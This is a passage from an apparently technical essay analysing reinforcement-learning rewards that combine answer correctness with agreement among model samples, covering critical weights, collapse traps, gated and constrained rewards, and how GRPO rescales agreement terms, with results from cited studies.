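The right-hand side is the critical weight. In the notation with a bonus coefficient λ, the condition is λ < g/Δ. For the right and wrong answers in the table above, g is 1 and Δ is 0.8, so the critical weight is again 0.8/1.8 = 0.444.

For the model that answered 15 six times and the correct 12 four times, the majority-vote reward gives a Δ of 1 and a critical weight of 0.5. Measuring agreement by the share of matching samples gives a Δ of 0.2 and a critical weight of 0.17. A truth weight of 0.2 lies between these critical weights, so the two definitions ranked those answers differently.

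If the checker makes no errors and the agreement term stays between 0 and 1, then g equals 1 and Δ is at most 1, so the critical weight is at most 0.5. Any truth weight above 0.5 then favours a right answer over any wrong one. This guarantee fails when g is below 1.

Below the critical weight, an agent facing fixed peers loses accuracy because accuracy trades off against agreement. If the agent told the truth, its agreement would fall by Δ, and further training could not recover that loss.

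### What lowers g

Checker errors lower g. If they are random, g equals J, which is 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates. Gupta and Joshi report measurements on the MATH-500 test set for both the language-model judge whose J was about 0.50 and a rule-based checker, which rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

| Truth term | g | Critical weight if Δ = 0.2 | Critical weight if Δ = 1 |
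|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Language-model judge | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Random checker errors are much more dangerous in a blended reward than in a pure truth reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the pure case in *Rate or Fate?*. They call the probability of a wrong answer p and derive the speed at which GRPO changes it:

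dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong answers disappear if J is positive, with noise only slowing the process, and become dominant if J is negative. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

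In a blend with fixed peers, the true answer earns w·J − (1 − w)·Δ more reward than the false one, where Δ is the false answer's lead in agreement. The true answer therefore earns more only if J is above Δ(1 − w)/w. If w is 0.5 and Δ is 0.6, agreement gives the false answer a lead of 0.30. The rule-based checker gives the true answer a lead of 0.45, so the true answer earns more reward overall. The judge gives it a lead of only 0.25, so the false answer earns more. Either checker would eventually have led the model to the truth if it had been the whole reward, because J would only have had to be above zero.

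The value of g is also lower on hard questions, where a popular answer is most likely to be false. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without a reference answer and wrongly rejects 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of questions but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Even if this checker never accepted a wrong answer, g would be 0.99 on the easiest quarter and 0.51 on the hardest.

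The share of wrong answers that the checker rejected also fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them became stronger. Since g cannot exceed this share, it was at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one. For a false answer that leads by 0.2 in agreement, the critical weight is then at least 0.23 with the weaker model and 0.54 with the stronger one. A truth weight that is high enough early in training may therefore be too low later.

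An agent's own uncertainty has the same effect as a noisy checker. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one the agent's evidence favors is right with probability q. Its expected truth score is q and the other answer's is 1 − q, so g is 2q − 1. If the other answer is more popular and leads by 0.2 on agreement, an agent that is 90% sure has a g of 0.8 and follows its evidence when w is above 0.2. An agent that is 60% sure has a g of 0.2 and needs a w above 0.5, so less certain agents give in to the popular answer under less pressure to conform.

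The two effects multiply, giving g = J(2q − 1). If the language-model judge scores the agent that is 60% sure, g falls to 0.10 and the critical weight rises to 0.67. The agent's best guess has only a modest advantage here, so following the consensus loses little accuracy on any one question, but the loss adds up over thousands of questions.

### From one question to an accuracy curve

Each question has its own critical weight. If the agent always gives the answer with the higher expected reward, its accuracy at a truth weight w is the share of questions whose critical weight is below w. A graph of accuracy against w is therefore the cumulative distribution of the critical weights.

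Suppose an agent knows the right answers to 100 questions and the checker is perfect. On 40 of the questions, a false answer is more popular than the true one. The table gives the agent's accuracy under three assumptions about those 40 questions.

| Lead of the false answer in agreement | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on all 40 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
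| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 64% | 70% | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 on all 40 (majority-vote reward) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The first and third rows change abruptly, at w = 0.17 and w = 0.5 respectively, while the middle row changes gradually. The choice of agreement term alone can cause this difference. Under the majority-vote reward, every false majority leads by exactly 1, whether it has 51% or 99% of the votes, so with a perfect checker every critical weight is 0.5. An agreement term based on vote shares preserves the differences between questions, which spreads out the critical weights. Checker errors also spread them out if the error rate varies between questions.

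The middle row also shows why a frontier over many questions tends to bulge outwards. As w rises, the agent first switches to the truth on the questions where this lowers agreement the least. Gaining the first 20 points of accuracy lowers average agreement by 5 points, and gaining the next 20 lowers it by 15. A designer who values agreement for its own sake might sensibly stop halfway, at a truth weight of one third.

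### When the peers are copies of the agent

In most language-model training, the peers are other samples from the same model, so they change whenever the agent does. Take a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Let p now be the share of copies that answer truly, and let agreement be the share of other copies that give the same answer. In a large group, the expected rewards are

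- true answer: w + (1 − w)·p
- false answer: (1 − w)·(1 − p)

The true answer earns more only if

p > (1 − 2w) / (2(1 − w))

| Truth weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that must already be right | 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

At w = 0.25 the threshold is an accuracy of one third. In a model that is right 30% of the time, a true answer earns 0.475 and a false one earns 0.525. Training makes the false answer more common, which raises its reward further, until the model is always wrong. With the same weight, in a model that is right 40% of the time, a true answer earns 0.55 and a false one earns 0.45, so training makes the true answer more common until the model is always right.

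Accuracy and agreement do not trade off here, because both are 1 when every copy is right. That outcome dominates every other, so the frontier is a single point. Training can still trap a model in the outcome where every copy is wrong. Agreement is also 1 there, but accuracy is 0, so the model loses all its accuracy without gaining any agreement.

The model stays there because the average reward across the group falls before it rises. At w = 0.25, the average is 0.75 when all copies are wrong and 1 when all are right, but it drops to about 0.49 when some 42% are right. The copies would have to pass through a long stretch of disagreement to reach the better outcome, and an algorithm that follows small improvements goes back to the all-wrong state.

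One might hope to escape by training each answer for the good of the whole group instead of its own score. Gao and colleagues distinguish these two aims. An update can raise each answer's own reward while treating the other answers as given, which leads to a Nash equilibrium, or it can also count the answer's effect on the rewards of the others. When agreement is a matter of matching in pairs, counting that effect doubles the pull of agreement. The threshold at w = 0.25 then rises from 33% to 42%, the low point of the average reward. The trap gets larger, even though the group's best outcome is still for every copy to be right. (GRPO counts a pairwise agreement term at less than full strength, which shifts the threshold again.)

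Truth-only training has no such threshold. In Rad and colleagues' equation, all-right and all-wrong are both resting points, but when J is positive only all-right attracts, so a model with any chance of a right answer moves towards it. With a perfect checker, adding agreement between copies makes all-wrong attract too whenever w is below 0.5. With a noisy checker, the threshold becomes 1/2 − wJ/(2(1 − w)). For the language-model judge at w = 0.25, the threshold is 42%, compared with 33% for a perfect checker, and all-wrong stops attracting only when w reaches 0.67.

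The copies formula is the critical weight again, with a lead that changes during training, so it matters when a truth term is added. In Shen and colleagues' example, 18 of 32 responses gave the same wrong answer and 10 were right, so the false answer led by about 0.25 in vote share and the critical weight was 0.20. If one round of majority-vote training doubles the odds of the false answer, its lead grows to 0.52 and the critical weight to 0.34. After five such rounds, the critical weight is 0.49. Setting w to 0.25 therefore steers this model to the truth if it is done from the beginning, but not if it is done one round later.

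### Telling a trade-off from a trap

The two kinds of failure can produce identical accuracy curves, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. The table compares the first example, in which the right answer is unpopular and the peers are fixed, with the case in which the peers are copies.

| | Fixed peers | Copies of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always right: accuracy, agreement | 1, 0.2 | 1, 1 |
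| Agent always wrong: accuracy, agreement | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Agreement gained by being wrong | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kind of failure | Real trade-off | Training trap |
| Depends on the starting model? | No | Yes |

The last row suggests a way to test whether a failure was a trap, by training a model at a high truth weight until it is accurate and then lowering the weight to the value that caused the failure. If the model stays accurate, the original failure was a trap, and the same schedule is a way to avoid it. Against fixed peers, the popular false answer returns as soon as w is below the critical weight. Among copies, a model that is right 90% of the time is above the threshold at every truth weight, so it stays accurate.

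Self-agreement does not always produce a trap, because the model may be unable to get every answer right. Consider a model that reasons its way to the right answer 80% of the time and makes scattered errors otherwise. Two of its samples agree about 64% of the time. A model that answers 0 to everything, as Qwen2.5-3B eventually did, has an agreement of 1 and an accuracy near 0. Neither outcome dominates the other. Between the two strategies overall, the agreement gap Δ is 0.36 and the accuracy gap g is 0.8, so the constant answer earns more whenever w is below 0.31. This trade-off is real as long as the model cannot reason more reliably. If more training would make its reasoning reliable, accuracy and agreement could both reach 1, and settling on the constant answer would be a trap. Copies that receive different evidence also face a real trade-off, because their honest answers will differ.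 For agents with noisy signals, economists can write down the frontier between accuracy and agreement exactly.

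## Sums, gates and constraints as ways to combine the two terms

In a weighted sum, agreement can make up for being wrong, so a popular mistake can score higher than a correct answer if the truth weight is low enough. Designers can prevent this by limiting when agreement counts. A gate rewards agreement only on answers that a checker has accepted, while a fallback uses agreement only where the checker returns no verdict. A constraint instead sets a minimum accuracy, and the trainer adjusts the weight during training to maintain it.

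### The same eleven answers under each rule

Of the eleven answers to the earlier arithmetic question, four are 12 (correct), six are 15 and one is 9. C is the share of the other ten samples that match a given answer, and w is 0.1, below this group's critical weight of 0.17.

| Rule | 12 (right) | 15 (wrong, popular) | 9 (wrong, rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: w·T + (1 − w)·C | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0 |
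| Gate: T·(w + (1 − w)·C) | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback, checker reaches a verdict: T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback, checker reaches no verdict: C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constraint, after one adjustment of w | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0 |

When the two terms are summed, the popular wrong answer earns the highest reward. The group's mean reward is 0.38, so GRPO gives even the right answers a slightly negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) shows in general that a correct answer can get a negative advantage when correctness is only one part of the reward.

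The gate multiplies the whole reward by T, so a right answer gets the same reward as it would under the sum, and a wrong answer gets nothing. With a perfect checker, a gated reward has no critical weight, because a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one at any w above 0.

The fallback rewards only correctness when the checker returns a verdict and only agreement when it doesn't. In the second case, a popular wrong answer again gets a higher reward than a less common correct one.

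The last row assumes an accuracy floor of 80%. Only 36% of the samples are right, so the trainer raises w, here from 0.10 to 0.25, and the right answer moves ahead.

### Sums and gates in the same experiment

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared most of these rules in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, using otherwise identical training runs on mathematics problems. In one experiment, the second reward was for responses shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, it was for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. Neither reward measured agreement, but both were, like agreement, much easier to earn than correctness. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

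| Rule | Qwen3-1.7B, short | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, short | Qwen3-4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Sum with 0.9 on correctness | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Pay only if both hold | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Constraint with a multiplier | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
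| Gate | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

Under the equal sum with a reward for brevity, both models stopped reasoning and wrote a guess about nine tokens long. Putting 90% of the weight on correctness worked in one experiment, with the larger model, and failed in the other three. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers. With every weight, the smaller model ended up giving almost only negative answers, though lower weights delayed this. These failures occurred at truth weights well above 0.5, which in theory should be safe with a perfect checker. They happened partly because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group.

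The strict gate, which rewards an answer only if both conditions hold, failed in three of the four experiments. A long, correct solution received no reward, so the model had no incentive to keep reasoning. Rewarding only answers that are both correct and in the majority would cause the same problem. In the eleven-answer group, no answer would receive a reward. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on the reconstruction of impaired speech, notes a related weakness in multiplying two scores, since raising one score adds little to the product while the other is low.

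The gate that worked has the form T·(1 + λC)/(1 + λ), or equivalently T·(w + (1 − w)·C) with w = 1/(1 + λ). A right answer that matches no other sample still earns w. Compared with training on correctness alone, this gate combined with the reward for brevity shortened responses by 33% for the small model and 44% for the large one, and lowered the solve rate by 3 to 5 points.

A gate can also make changes to a reward's weight have the effect the designer expects. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for correctness and another for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct responses, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of long responses. Under ordinary GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME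 from 50.2% to 53.3% but lowered it on MATH from 94.1% to 93.2%.

### RoAR, a gated reward for similar reasoning

The method of Son and colleagues, called RoAR, puts a gate on agreement itself. For each question, the model writes six solutions, and the trainer compares the reasoning in every pair:

s(i, j) = α · s_meaning(i, j) + (1 − α) · s_words(i, j)

The first part is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). The second is the F1 score for the words they share, which is high only if each text contains most of the other's words. With α at 0.5, the two parts count equally. A solution's agreement score, a, is its average similarity to the other five solutions, whether or not those are correct.

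The reward adds this score only if the final answer is right:

R = F + 2·T + T·a

F is 1 when the output follows the required format. Correctness has a weight of 2 and agreement a weight of 1, so w is 0.67, ignoring the format term.

In the main run, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 55.5% on five benchmarks after training with the bonus on 7,000 mathematics problems, compared with 49.5% for GRPO without the bonus. Giving the bonus to every solution, right or wrong, reduced the average to 51.9%. Comparing solutions only with other correct ones reduced it to 52.2%. The bonus added almost no training time.

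Son and colleagues also varied the weight on agreement while keeping the weight of 2 on correctness.

| Weight on agreement | 0 (GRPO) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth weight w | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mean accuracy | 49.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

Accuracy peaks in the middle of the sweep and doesn't collapse at the lowest truth weight, which is unsurprising because the gate prevents wrong answers from earning any agreement bonus. The sweep therefore measures how strongly to favour typical solutions over unusual ones when both are right. It doesn't show how much weight truth needs to overcome a popular mistake.

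The six-point gain is also unusually large for the method. Across three random seeds, the gains were 0.1, −0.9 and 6.0 points, averaging 1.7. The main run, the test without the gate and the weight sweep all used the third seed, so differences of a few points between weights may be due to chance. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the average gain over three seeds was 1.4 points.

The evidence on reasoning quality is more encouraging. Annotators checked solutions to 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly, judging whether the reasoning supported the answer without knowing which model wrote each solution. They found spurious reasoning, meaning unresolved errors or too little support, in 18% of the RoAR model's solutions and 32% of the GRPO model's. A model trained to favour unusual solutions had the highest rate, 37%. A language model applying the same guidelines also found the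 lowest rate in RoAR's solutions, but the gap was smaller, with 35% for RoAR and 42% for GRPO.

RoAR did not make the final answers more uniform. At least three out of four samples gave the same answer on 48.8% of problems, compared with 48.7% under GRPO. Agreement is useful here mainly as a proxy for sound reasoning, and this reward would be of little use to a designer who wants consensus for its own sake.

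The proxy can also misrank solutions that reach the correct answer. One problem asked for the price of barley in a small country under free trade. Two solutions gave the right price, $1, but one of them described the country's imports as exports. The flawed solution had an agreement score of 0.788, and the sound one had 0.671. Even when every solution in a group reaches the right answer, RoAR favours the more typical reasoning, which in this case contained the mistake.

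### What a gate inherits from its checker

A gate can tolerate some random checker errors. The worst case for agreement is when no other sample gives the right answer and nearly all of them give the same wrong one. The language-model judge described earlier passes 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, so the right answer's expected gated reward is 0.838w and the wrong answer's is 0.336. The right answer earns more if w is above 0.40, compared with 0.67 for a plain sum. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, any positive w is enough for the gate.

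The gate gives no such protection against a wrong answer that always passes. Suppose the checker accepts both the correct answer, 12, and the wrong answer, 15, in the eleven-answer group. A pure truth reward would score them equally. At w = 0.1, the gated reward is 0.37 for 12 and 0.55 for 15, and 15 scores higher at every weight below 1. Its bonus grows as more samples contain the same mistake. Adding gated agreement to a checker that the model can fool is therefore worse than using the checker alone.

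False rejections also do more harm with a gate than with a sum. If the checker rejects a correct answer, the sum at w = 0.1 still gives a reward of 0.27 for agreement, but the gate gives zero. This matters for rule-based mathematics checkers, whose errors are mostly false rejections.

When every sample is wrong, a gate makes all rewards zero. This prevents agreement from reinforcing a shared mistake, but it also means the model learns nothing from its hardest questions. The most common reason for using agreement is to train on questions that lack a checker, and a gate can't do this because it needs every answer to be checked.

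### ACRE, which pays a little for consistent mistakes

One method did best when it rewarded some agreement on wrong answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, ACRE, which trains a model to answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The model reasons and chooses an option. The trainer then shuffles the options, gives the model back its reasoning, and asks it to choose again. The second choice shows whether the answer follows from the reasoning or depends on an option's position.

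The table gives their best settings. The total assumes that a right first answer earns 1 from the truth term and leaves out the smaller rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

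On MMVU, a test of video understanding, accuracy was 64.3% with no reward for repeating a wrong answer, 65.6% with a reward of 0.3 and 62.9% with a reward of 0.5. GRPO without the consistency check scored 60.8%. The model gave the same answer after a shuffle 74.6% of the time, up from 49.8% under GRPO.

ACRE and RoAR measure different kinds of agreement, so this need not conflict with RoAR's finding that rewarding agreement among wrong solutions reduced accuracy. RoAR compares separate samples, so without its gate, a wrong solution earns a larger bonus when other samples resemble it, and a common mistake can become more common. ACRE compares two answers based on the same piece of reasoning, so a wrong answer that only one sample gives can earn the 0.3 as easily as one that every sample gives.

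The amounts differ too. Even with a consistency reward of 0.5, ACRE gives less for repeating a wrong answer than for getting either answer right. The consistency reward has the most influence when no sample in a group is right on either pass, because it then determines which wrong answers are reinforced. This may be why 0.5 did worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a moderate reward stabilizes training by encouraging coherent reasoning.

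No experiment isolates the kind of agreement as the cause. RoAR trained a text model on mathematics, while ACRE trained a vision model on multiple-choice questions. The comparison of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 also comes from only one benchmark. Still, a designer can reasonably treat consistency between two passes as less dangerous than an answer's popularity among samples.

### JURY-RL, where votes propose and proofs decide

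A gate needs a verdict on every answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by checking only the most common one. For each question, the model writes eight solutions. Software then translates the question and the majority answer into Lean and searches for a proof, so the method needs no answer key. If the software finds a proof, every solution with that answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0.

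A failed search is evidence against the majority answer, though not proof that it is wrong, since the translation may be faulty or the proof too hard to find. In tests on the training set, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean system accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right ones. If 70% of majority answers are right overall, these figures imply that only about 31% of the unverified ones are. Rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof would therefore reward a mistake more than two-thirds of the time.

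Paying nothing would be safe, but GRPO would then learn nothing from the question. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero, which penalizes the majority answer and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. Let m be the majority's share of the samples, and let z be the share of the *other minority samples* that match a given minority answer. The rewards are

- majority answer: −cm + cm²
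- minority answer: m·(z − average z) + cm²

The rewards add up to zero, and c, which sets the penalty on the majority, was 0.01 in the experiments.

In the eleven-answer group, the proposal is 15. Lean should find no proof, so the fallback applies. With m at 6/11, the right answer 12 receives 0.085, the majority answer 15 receives −0.002, and the lone 9 receives −0.324. GRPO rescales these to advantages of +0.77, −0.02 and −2.94. The update favours the right answer, which was never checked, because it is the most popular minority answer. If 9 had been right, training would have strongly discouraged it.

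The penalty on the majority is almost zero in this group, but it matters when nearly all samples agree. If seven of eight give the same unverified answer, GRPO's rescaling turns the tiny difference in reward into an advantage of −0.38 for each of the seven and +2.65 for the dissenter. This can break a false consensus, but it can also damage a true one, since Lean fails to confirm 12% of right answers. When all eight agree, every reward is zero and nothing changes.

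Chen and colleagues tested several fallbacks on three models. The table gives average scores across nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote, no proofs | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proofs, then pay the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
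| Proofs, then pay a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Proofs, then pay nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proofs, then ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

ResZero nearly matched or slightly exceeded training on true labels for all three models, a strong result for a method that uses none. The explanation for the third row is less convincing. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse, because this version did worse than ordinary voting. But by their formula the two rewards are identical, since the majority answer gets a reward of 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The 7.2-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B must therefore come from chance or an unreported difference between the runs. ResZero's advantage over giving an unverified majority no reward is 0.7 to 1.9 points, which is smaller than that gap, so the case for penalizing the majority is weaker than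 the case for not rewarding it.

Lean also doesn't remove the dependence on a checker. About 15% of the answers that the system accepted were wrong, mostly because of faults in the steps before the proof, and every sample that gave such an answer received full reward. With a language-model judge, about 24% of accepted answers were wrong, although the judge accepted more of the right ones.

### A floor on accuracy that sets the weight

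Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose the lowest acceptable accuracy, τ, and ask for as much agreement as possible above it:

maximize average C, subject to average T ≥ τ

The usual method gives the truth term a multiplier, μ, and trains on C + μ·T. For any fixed μ, this is equivalent to the weighted sum with w = μ/(1 + μ). *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same equivalence for a penalty on long reasoning, where the fixed penalty weight acts as a fixed multiplier.

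A constrained method differs by changing μ during training. Adapted to an accuracy floor, the update that *AP-GRPO* uses is

new μ = max(0, μ + β·(τ − measured accuracy))

where β sets the size of the step. In the eleven-answer group, w = 0.1 corresponds to μ = 0.11. With τ at 0.80, β at 0.5 and accuracy at 0.36 across the batch, μ rises to 0.33 and w to 0.25, as in the first table. Once accuracy exceeds the floor, μ falls and agreement counts for more. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this rise and fall in an experiment that made a model more helpful while limiting harmful output.

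People already use accuracy floors of this kind in other fields. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to choose among numerical methods for simulating chemical reactions. The agent minimizes computation, and a multiplier raises the penalty for inaccuracy whenever average violations exceed the allowed level.

A floor is easier to explain than a weight, and it can specify a middle outcome that no fixed weight selects. It also adapts if the critical weight changes during training. But the floor applies to average accuracy, so a model with a floor of 80% may give popular falsehoods on the fifth of questions where they gain the most agreement. *LACONIC* (2026), which limits average response length, treats averaging as an advantage because hard problems can use more tokens than easy ones.

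Checker errors also distort the floor. With the language-model judge, a model that is right 33% of the time has a measured accuracy of 50%, so it would satisfy a floor of 50%. A perfect model would score only 84%, so a floor of 90% would make μ keep rising and leave agreement with almost no influence. If the judge starts to accept more wrong answers as the model improves, measured accuracy goes up and the method lowers the truth weight when it should raise it. Measuring accuracy for the floor on a separate set of questions with reliable answers would avoid this.

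The multiplier may also adjust too slowly. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its samples and gives the same wrong answer on the rest, and agreement is the share of matching samples. Let μ start at 0, with τ at 0.8 and β at 0.1, and let each round of training double the odds of whichever answer earns more. The wrong answer earns more for the first 13 rounds. By round 14, μ is large enough for the right answer to earn more, but only about one sample in 12,000 is still right, so there is almost nothing left to reinforce. Slow adjustment may have contributed to the collapse of the constrained runs by Li and colleagues, which ended about as badly as the equal sums. Starting with a large multiplier and letting it fall would avoid the problem in this example.

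## How the training algorithm changes the weight that takes effect

Even if the truth weight stays fixed throughout training, the weight that takes effect may differ. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and trains on the result. The subtraction does no harm if a reward depends only on the answer it scores. But an agreement term also depends on the other answers in the group, so the subtraction changes how much agreement counts. The division changes it again, by a different amount on each question.

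### Why subtracting the mean matters

Suppose one more sample in a group answers 15. Every other sample that answered 15 then gets a larger agreement reward, which raises the group mean. Because GRPO compares the new sample's reward with that mean, the increase offsets part of the reward the new sample gets for matching the others.

Gao and colleagues turn this into an exact identity. Let own(y) be the reward that an answer y can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that its groupmates can expect when y is in the group. On average, training favours answers with a high value of

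own(y) + α·ext(y)

The value of α depends on the algorithm. It is 1 for the exact gradient of the group's average reward. It is 0 for REINFORCE, an older method whose baseline does not depend on the group, so each answer follows only its own reward. For GRPO with K samples per question, α is −1/(K − 1). This is always negative, so an answer gains by lowering its groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament, in which each answer tries to beat the others. (Their identity leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

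If an agreement or diversity term compares answers m at a time and treats them symmetrically, GRPO keeps only a fraction of the weight that the exact gradient gives it:

(K − m) / (m(K − 1))

For terms that compare answers in pairs, m is 2. GRPO keeps none of the weight in groups of 2, one third in groups of 4 and three sevenths in groups of 8, and the share stays below one half at any group size. In a group of 2, the answers either match and both get the bonus, or differ and neither does, so the bonus cancels out when GRPO compares them.

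### Agreement among copies

The earlier example of copies, with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, uses pairwise agreement, so the identity applies to it. Gao and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their theorem. If a share p of the copies is right, the two answers have these values, apart from a constant common to both:

- true answer: w + (1 − w)(1 + α)·p
- false answer: (1 − w)(1 + α)·(1 − p)

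When p is close to zero, the true answer has the higher value only if w is above (1 + α)/(2 + α). Above that weight, training favours the true answer from any starting point where the model sometimes gives it. The table also shows the effective truth weight, which is the weight that would have the same effect if each answer followed only its own reward.

| Update | α | Effective truth weight at w = 0.25 | Share of copies that must already be right at w = 0.25 | Truth weight above which truth wins from any start |
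|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1 | 0.14 | 42% | 2/3 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.25 | 33% | 1/2 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −1/7 | 0.28 | 31% | 6/13 (0.46) |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | −1/3 | 0.33 | 25% | 0.40 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | −1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The GRPO figures in the last column are easy to check by hand. In a group of four with one right answer and three identical wrong ones, the right answer gets a reward of w. Each wrong answer matches two of the other three, so it gets (1 − w) × 2/3, which is less than w when w is above 0.40. If all four answers make the same mistake, each gets the highest possible reward for agreement, but the group provides no learning signal under GRPO because every reward equals the mean.

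GRPO therefore lowers the risk of reinforcing popular mistakes, because it weakens the effect of agreement, most of all in small groups. In groups of 64, the threshold is 0.496, almost the same as when each answer's update depends only on its own reward.

The majority-vote reward needs its own calculation because it is not a pairwise term: a single sample can change the winning answer and with it the rewards of the whole group. When right answers are rare, the typical mixed group of three or more has one right answer and otherwise identical wrong ones. The right answer receives w and each wrong one receives 1 − w. Replacing the right answer with another copy of the mistake would not change the winner, so the other samples' rewards would stay the same and α has no effect. The right answer prevails from any starting point only if w is above one half, whatever the group size. Gao and colleagues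 similarly conclude that GRPO changes only the step size in TTRL, the label-free method that trains on majority votes.

The problem also disappears when the peers are outside the group. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses majority-vote training both when a model's own samples supply the vote and when another model's samples do. In the second case, the first model's answers can't change the vote during an update, so they don't affect each other's rewards. Subtracting the mean then leaves the written weight unchanged.

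### A test on opinion surveys

Gao and colleagues tested their theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer with one letter, as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. They wanted repeated samples to match the country's distribution, so if 60% of respondents chose A, the model should answer A 60% of the time.

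An answer's reward was twice the share of respondents who chose it, minus the share of other responses in the group that gave the same answer. The subtracted share penalizes agreement, and without it the model would always give the most popular answer. GRPO weakens this penalty just as it weakens a bonus, so the theory predicts the model will choose the most popular answer too often. The table gives the prediction for a question with a 60–40 split and the measured error on 510 unseen questions. Error is the squared distance between the model's distribution and the survey's.

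| Training | Predicted answers on a 60–40 question | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.197 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100–0 | 0.491 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 80–20 | 0.181 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 73–27 | 0.179 |
| Own reward only | 70–30 | 0.131 |
| Exact gradient, groups of 2 | 60–40 | 0.081 |

With groups of 2, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured shares of the most common answer had a correlation of 0.995.

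This is strong evidence for the identity, especially since Gao and colleagues made their predictions before running the experiments. It is less direct evidence about consensus rewards, because their training experiments all encourage variety and none rewards agreement alongside correctness. The thresholds for copies therefore remain predictions.

### When a different coefficient is enough

For symmetric terms, a designer can compensate by multiplying the coefficient λ by m(K − 1)/(K − m). For pairwise terms, this multiplier is 3 in groups of 4 and 7/3 in groups of 8. No multiplier works in groups of 2, because the term's effective weight is zero for any λ.

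Gao and colleagues confirmed this on a simple task with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. With groups of 4 and λ = 1, the model trained with GRPO chose the best option 88% of the time. Tripling λ reduced this to 54%, the same share the exact gradient gives at λ = 1. With groups of 2, the model always chose the best option, even at λ = 5.

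Changing the coefficient does not work in general when the similarity or difference between two answers benefits one more than the other. In one experiment, the reward multiplied each answer's quality by a bonus for differing from the others in its group. With groups of two, raising the coefficient from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's answers less varied. The gated reward of Son and colleagues has a similar asymmetry. A wrong solution that resembles a right one raises the right one's bonus without earning a bonus itself, so the simple multiplier does not apply.

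The general correction is an estimator called Team-GRPO. It computes the group's total reward, then recomputes it with one answer removed, and gives that answer credit for the difference, after adjusting for group size:

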